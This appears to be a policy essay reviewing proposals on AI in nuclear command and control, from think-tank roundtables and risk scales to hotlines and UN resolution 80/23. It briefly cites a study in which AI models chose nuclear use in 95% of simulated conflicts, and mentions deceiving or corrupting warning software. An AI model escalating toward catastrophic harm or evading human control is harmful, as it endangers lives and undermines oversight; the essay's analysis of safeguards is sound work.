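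The brief's case against relying on a human to make the final decision depends heavily on one sentence. If an AI system reports an enemy launch, Chaudhry and Klein wrote, "studies suggest it is unlikely that human agents would oppose this conclusion". They cite no such study. Their footnote cites a 2021 BBC News feature on why people trust machines too much, and they write that researchers have demonstrated this bias "in other domains".

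Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, repeated the argument more cautiously in a 2025 essay for the Federation of American Scientists, dropping the reference to studies and writing that opposition "may prove unlikely". He also noted that people sometimes distrust automation too much. The essay opens with what he regards as a rare case of an officer overruling the machine. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported several American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on as an attack.

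The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), first released in 2023, provides some evidence against FLI's claim. In its tabletop exercise on decisions in nuclear command, players discounted what AI tools told them and trusted human advisers more. But players know that no missiles are coming, and they may be more wary of AI when they know it is being studied. The exercise also tested advice on decisions rather than a warning of attack. FLI's claim is therefore unproven rather than wrong. The West Point experiment, in which trained cadets deferred less often than civilians, also suggests that deference varies with the person and the task.

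### The expert roundtables

FLI paid for the event at which Aguirre's essay circulated, a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held on 27 February 2025 for 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. The participants broadly agreed that AI was already part of American early warning and signals processing. In September 2025, however, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. The contradiction may come from different definitions of AI, since the roundtable counted rule-based software as "classic AI". Kimball's proposals have the same ambiguity. Unless a rule about "AI" in warning systems specifies which kinds it covers, it will also apply to software that has run for decades.

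The participants considered maintenance a low-risk use of AI, and planning, targeting and decision support high-risk uses. They knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI. The most useful of the five recommendations that followed is to compare AI with other ways of getting the same benefit before adopting it. For example, a change of doctrine might give a president more time than any software would.

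*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, by a fellow in a Federation of American Scientists programme, proposes filling the gap in guidance with a common set of tests written by the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency that maintains US warheads. Testers would first measure how often a model invents information, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would then observe operators using the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, and subject both the model and its operators to simulated attacks. The test of operators is roughly the study that was missing from the Future of Life Institute's support for its claim.

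The memo sets no threshold for the test results that would keep a system out of service. Strategic Command would also help test the tools it wants to use. Kimball proposes independent audits but does not say who would conduct them or how outsiders would gain access to classified systems.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held the second roundtable with FLI on 10 February 2026, with more than 60 people attending. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists policy options for discussion rather than a consensus. Under one option, an administrative "firebreak", a tool approved for maintenance or logistics could not move into a more sensitive role without new review, testing and authorisation. This would address the gradual spread that Shanahan described better than a barrier at launch would. Participants also warned against systems that automatically shorten deliberation,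 and one panellist argued that slow communication between rivals can itself calm a crisis. In January 2026, the Pentagon had adopted an "AI-first" strategy to speed up its use of AI.

### The case for AI in planning and advice

Participants in the 2026 roundtable also received a strong case for giving AI a larger role. Its author, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a former deputy director for strategic stability on the US Joint Staff. Long points out that American missile warning is already highly automated, so AI's false alarms should be compared with those of today's system rather than with a perfect system. By that standard, he considers the added risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest", though he gives no figures. AI could combine sensor data with records of past launches and intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness. In the imagined attack on the air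 base, knowing that the enemy's nuclear forces were not on alert might have led a better model to the right answer.

According to Long, machine learning already helps sort the satellite images on which American planners base nuclear and conventional targets, because there are too many for people to examine. Long thinks this may prevent errors like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kimball's ban would forbid this routine practice if it covers image sorting. Otherwise, AI will have influenced the target list before the ban applies.

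Long describes a similar gradation in advice to a president, who now has a paper binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. A tablet could display the same pages, then link to databases, then anticipate the president's questions, and eventually recommend a course of action. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before. He puts AI that redesigns an attack in real time, for example by reassigning missiles after one fails, near the dangerous end. He and Kimball seem to disagree mostly about the steps in between.

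Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants AI to estimate how an enemy would react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines American planners considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model of China's leaders, aims and forces might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input, and humans would still choose the course of action and the targets. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts such reactions better than people do.

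The argument has some force. Planners already make guesses of this kind, often without stating them, and a model that estimated the risk of nuclear retaliation at one in eight might dissuade them from a strike that looked attractive. But it is hard to establish that the model predicts better than planners do. There have been too few wars between nuclear powers to check whether such a forecast is accurate, yet the number looks precise and may carry more weight than a general's hunch.

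Peters mentions a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. A model with that tendency would exaggerate the danger if it were used to simulate the Chinese leadership. That might lead American commanders to hold back or to strike first.

Peters's second example conflicts directly with Kimball's proposal. In it, a commander asks the model which of several nuclear responses to a Chinese nuclear attack would be most likely to end the war. Kimball wants no AI in adaptive targeting at that point. In his September editorial, which does not name Peters, he warns that menus of options generated by algorithms may "neglect creative, human-centered solutions".

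### Human choices and the place of a firebreak

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, questions whether launch-stage barriers address a real danger. According to the commentary, political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, are too sure of their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. It cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It argues that the greater dangers are that AI will feed an arms race, mislead decision-makers, and help guide weapons that leave them only minutes to respond.

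Long's essay contains a counterexample. The Soviet Union, which had no clear succession and little trust between civilian leaders and officers, built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once activated, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions were met. A ruler who fears a decapitating strike and trusts no deputy may want an automated system, so a ban on automated launch still has a purpose. The Chinese procurement evidence is also weak, because a military would be unlikely to advertise its most sensitive nuclear projects.

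ACA and the commentary largely agree on the other dangers. At an ACA event that September, Shanahan (2026) said in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most serious risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions, rather than from AI having direct authority over weapons. His view weakens the case for treating automated firebreaks as the main remedy and strengthens the case for disclosure and more time to decide.

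Paul Scharre and Michael Depp doubt that the Pentagon is in much of a hurry to adopt AI for nuclear uses. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they report that such uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some projects continue, such as NC3 cybersecurity. Scharre is himself wary of nuclear AI, and opposed a motion for greater reliance on it in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*. Their assessment makes Kimball's description of a "rush" look overstated for NC3 itself. It is less reassuring about Shanahan's indirect route, since AI used in planning and intelligence may still influence what reaches a nuclear briefing.

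ACA is trying to produce more precise proposals through a project with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network (ELN), funded by the Carnegie Corporation. Liang, who co-wrote the 2024 brief, coordinates the project. According to ELN's *Firebreaks*, earlier recommendations have been "tentative and scattershot", partly because military AI is new and nuclear operations are secret. That description fits some of ACA's own list. The partners plan to draw up a list of specific measures and assess them in the American context, partly through tabletop exercises. They will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work elsewhere, with ELN drawing on its European network.

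The partners list no results so far in their descriptions of the project. ACA's journal covered the subject again in two feature articles in November 2026. One, *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026), argues that security agreements between states must turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. The exercises could help if they gave some players the raw sensor data and others only the model's assessment, and compared how often each group recognised a false alarm.

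## The European Leadership Network's and Carnegie scholars' proposals for talks among nuclear powers

A safeguard that suits the United States may not suit Russia or China, whose doctrines and command systems differ. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) compared the five recognised nuclear powers for ELN, with funding from the US State Department's arms control bureau. ELN commissioned non-governmental experts to survey the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, and Saltini took the American evidence from public documents. The experts discussed the surveys at one workshop. At a second, participants from all five states played two tabletop exercises about a crisis in which they believed an adversary was using AI in its NC3 or had other AI-enhanced tools.

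Many players preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis, much as in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise. They trusted AI advice more when it matched what they already believed, and younger players trusted it more than older ones. Saltini reports these observations without figures. The finding about existing beliefs is more worrying, because it means AI advice to escalate would most influence a leader who already wanted to escalate.

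All five states see uses for AI in warning, intelligence, decision support and communications, and open sources suggest that none would accept fully automated nuclear decisions. Their priorities for AI probably vary with doctrine. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so Saltini expects it to favour AI that detects an attack and helps its forces survive and retaliate. Russia regards an attack on its NC3 as possible grounds for nuclear use, and is more concerned with keeping the system working afterwards. Britain always has at least one missile submarine on patrol and might use AI to protect its communications with the crew. Saltini infers these differences from doctrine and words them cautiously.

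The evidence is also uneven. French officials hardly discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, partly because they consider the technology immature and partly because French debate on deterrence is conservative. They worry more that other states will rely on AI too much. Saltini's evidence on what Russia wants from AI in NC3 comes entirely from Russian experts, some of whom see a possible role for AI in the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders. When the study appeared, China had not said whether a human would stay in the loop for nuclear decisions, though Xi did so a year later.

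### A risk scale and a moratorium

Saltini proposes that the five judge each use of AI on two sets of measures. One set describes the model: how interpretable it is, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how much it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability includes resistance to confident errors and cyberattack, as well as "alignment", the degree to which the model does what people want and stays under their control.

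The other set covers what the model is used for and how autonomously it operates. Saltini rates the impact of monitoring equipment and routing messages as low, and that of analysing sensor data as moderate. The rating is high for identifying targets, spotting launch preparations and suggesting courses of action in a crisis, and very high for autonomous retaliation.

The rating for sensor analysis seems too low. In the earlier example of the air base attack, the dangerous error was that a model mislabelled genuine sensor data. A government could rate such a model "moderate" and keep using it. Saltini gives no weights for combining the measures, though she suggests states could turn them into a scoring system. Her later work with Pan replaced the broad categories with a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch.

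The scale would support a moratorium on putting the riskiest models, particularly large language models, into the most sensitive parts of NC3. Saltini wants it to last until the technology becomes "entirely interpretable" and its technical risks are solved, which may never happen. In announcing Saltini's study, ELN set an easier condition, that the moratorium should last until states agree on a risk framework.

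For less dangerous models she recommends talks at two levels. American officials would discuss human control and over-reliance on automation with their Chinese and Russian counterparts. Unofficial experts, including people from AI companies, would work on technical questions such as how to test systems and make human oversight effective. She also proposes "fear mapping", in which states tell each other which nuclear uses of AI worry them. This would be easy, since a state can describe its fears without describing its systems. Her proposal for a shared laboratory, where the five would test their AI for weaknesses, is much less plausible. No government would want to show a rival how to deceive its warning software, although the five might test commercial models together.

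Saltini (2025) asked the European Union to take the lead in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*. She recommended an EU task force on AI and nuclear weapons to prepare for the next summit on military AI, a working paper for the 2026 NPT conference, and research to set thresholds for high-risk uses. The principle would be that a failure of AI must never have catastrophic consequences. Saltini thinks the EU's 2024 AI law qualifies the EU to lead, but the law exempts military systems, and France is the only member with nuclear weapons.

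### Unofficial talks among experts from the five

The Future of Life Institute has helped pay for unofficial talks of the kind Saltini recommends. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, have brought together non-governmental experts from the five states since 2021.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) summarises an online meeting held that June. The experts said their governments avoided the subject because of secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was immature, and even denial that it carried any risk. They thought a joint declaration on human responsibility for nuclear decisions "ought to be achievable" if the five kept the issue separate from their other disputes. But many of them also said the issue could not be discussed apart from threats to stability in cyberspace and outer space,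 a view Russia took at the United Nations the following year.

A meeting in Geneva in December 2024 produced a far stricter recommendation. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) lists among the experts' observations that military systems should not use any neural networks, the technology behind image recognition and language models. Rule-based software could support decisions if officers had other sources to compare it with. Taken literally, the ban on neural networks would forbid the satellite image sorting that Long describes as routine and some uses that Saltini rates as low-impact. The organisers note that participants disagreed on several points and that the summary is not a consensus, so it is unclear how much support the ban had.

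Other suggestions were easier to carry out. The five could add AI terms to their existing glossary of nuclear terms, set up a channel for quick communication when an AI system malfunctions, and conduct fail-safe reviews. They could also write joint guidelines against systems that would automatically launch a pre-emptive strike if an algorithm predicted an attack.

### Hotlines and notifications before a treaty

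In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, met in Rome and adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace. They called for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command and launch systems. Kimball also wants binding limits. Negotiators would have to decide which uses count as reckless, and most of the organisations' disagreements are about that question.

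Responding in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin writes that the treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time. Meanwhile, states could adopt confidence-building measures, which lower the risk that one state will misread another and could establish habits that a treaty would later rely on.

The model is the Vienna Document, under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange military information, announce major exercises and consult when tensions rise. A version for AI could begin with voluntary exchanges on each state's principles for human control, notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and procedures for communicating about AI incidents. Gryazin also proposes that states test their hotlines regularly and create new ones where none exist.

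If a fault in one state's warning software put its forces on alert, its rival might see bombers being readied and wonder whether an attack was coming. A call explaining the fault could keep the rival from raising its own alert, but a state planning a real attack could make the same call. The explanation would become credible only as the bombers visibly stood down. A hotline can therefore delay escalation, but it cannot create trust. The Vienna Document has the same weakness. When Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask Russia to explain its troop build-up, Russia did not answer.

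Gryazin wants the P5 to develop a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents, and how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems. On the last item, which is the most specific to AI, the five could discuss, for example, whether an AI assessment should ever be enough to raise an alert before people have checked it against separate data.

Gryazin also sets three minimum conditions for human control, which the Biden–Xi statement left undefined. Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

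Labelling AI output, as Shanahan also proposes, would meet the first condition. The second is much harder to meet. Saltini wrote in 2025 that no technique could make large, complex models interpretable without some loss of performance. A president told that a model is 94% confident learns very little about why it reached its conclusion. In practice, challenging the model would probably require analysts who had reached a view from other data. The third condition depends on forces that can survive an attack, so Gryazin supports taking weapons off high alert.

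### Carnegie scholars on entanglement

The Carnegie Endowment takes no institutional positions, so it has no proposal of its own on AI in NC3, only work by individual scholars. James Acton's research on entanglement is the most relevant. In his 2018 *International Security* article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton explained how a conventional attack on systems with both nuclear and conventional uses could lead to a nuclear war neither side had planned.

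If China, in a conventional war, disabled an American early-warning satellite because it was helping missile defences intercept Chinese conventional missiles, Washington might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". Washington might also fear that without the satellite it could no longer limit the damage from a later nuclear attack, and feel pressure to act while it still could. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window". The third mechanism, crisis instability, is the older idea that a state that expects to lose its nuclear forces may use them first.

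AI could add to the first danger. If one model processed data for both air defence and nuclear warning, an enemy would have an ordinary military reason to corrupt it. The victim could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to protect its own aircraft or hide a nuclear launch. Acton had already warned that a state might mistake cyber-espionage against its warning systems for an attack on them.

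Acton thought only unilateral steps were feasible at first. Governments would reorganise themselves so that war planners, equipment buyers and leaders in a crisis took the risk of escalation into account, and agreed restrictions might follow. Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi later proposed one such restriction, keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites. Tong Zhao and Li Bin had examined the problem from the Chinese side in a 2017 Carnegie volume that Acton edited, and thought its risks were underappreciated.

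### What other states could check

States can track satellites, so they could detect a breach of a keep-out zone, but they have no comparable way to monitor software. To check a ban on language models in a warning centre, for example, inspectors would have to examine classified software, and could learn how to deceive it. This difficulty led Herbert Lin of Stanford University to favour self-imposed limits in the 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

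Gryazin's measures need less verification. Either side can test a hotline by calling it. Other states can observe a large exercise by satellite and compare it with what its organisers announced, though they cannot see which software the organisers used. A fail-safe review is useful even if rivals never hear of it. A declaration of principles is the weakest of these measures because outsiders cannot check it, but it gives a country's own legislators and officers a standard to cite.

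This reply applies only to measures that are worthwhile even if a rival cheats. A moratorium on language models is one of them if the models are as unreliable as Saltini believes, because a state that keeps them out of its warning system then loses nothing when a rival secretly installs them. But if the models improve warning, that state may fall behind, and governments that expect this will be reluctant to agree to a moratorium.

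### The vote on resolution 80/23

In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a mild version of these ideas in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Mexico drafted the resolution, and its delegate stressed that it created no new process and cost nothing. Member states demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and to affirm that such systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Governments would share these policies with other states voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Member states also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

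The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

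Several governments had explained their positions when the draft was in committee. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025). The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records Russia's explanation, and its *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records India's. Mennesson and Harjani describe the positions of China and Pakistan in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

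| State | Vote | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK, US | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | Premature without shared definitions of AI and human control; nuclear-armed states should lead wider talks on strategic stability |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | The subject needs more deliberation; AI could improve NC3, and states should not stigmatise a whole technology |
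| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage and disclose their systems |

The Western objection has some basis in the resolution's text, which mentions benefits for disarmament and its verification but none for early warning. But it does not fully explain a vote against, since Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about AI's benefits and voted in favour, while Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities. In the same statement, the three Western powers repeated their pledge to keep human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The resolution's central demand covers NC3 systems as a whole rather than only "critical" actions, so it could be read as asking for more than they had promised, though they did not give this as a reason.

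Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This explanation fits the American position best. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that year, saying it risked leading to a "global governance regime". France and Britain did not oppose the broader resolution, so their objection seems to have been specific to nuclear weapons.

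Some states without nuclear weapons have the opposite concern, that rules for AI in nuclear command will make the weapons seem legitimate. Saltini reports that, according to confidential US government sources, this was why Washington removed the nuclear clause from its 2023 declaration on military AI. Mexico dealt with the problem by tying the demand for human control to the period before the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons. A treaty would have to satisfy both groups.

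Russia's complaint about definitions would be the easiest to test. The five already have a glossary, and agreeing on what "human control" means would not require them to reveal anything about their systems. If Russia refused even that, its complaint would look like an excuse to avoid the subject altogether.

There have been few official talks. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, six months before Biden and Xi made their statement. By February 2025 it was unclear whether those discussions would continue. Saltini knew of no official forum devoted to AI in nuclear systems at that point, although a working group in an American-led disarmament initiative had begun to discuss the subject. In July 2026 Gryazin was still urging the P5 to draw up a common agenda.
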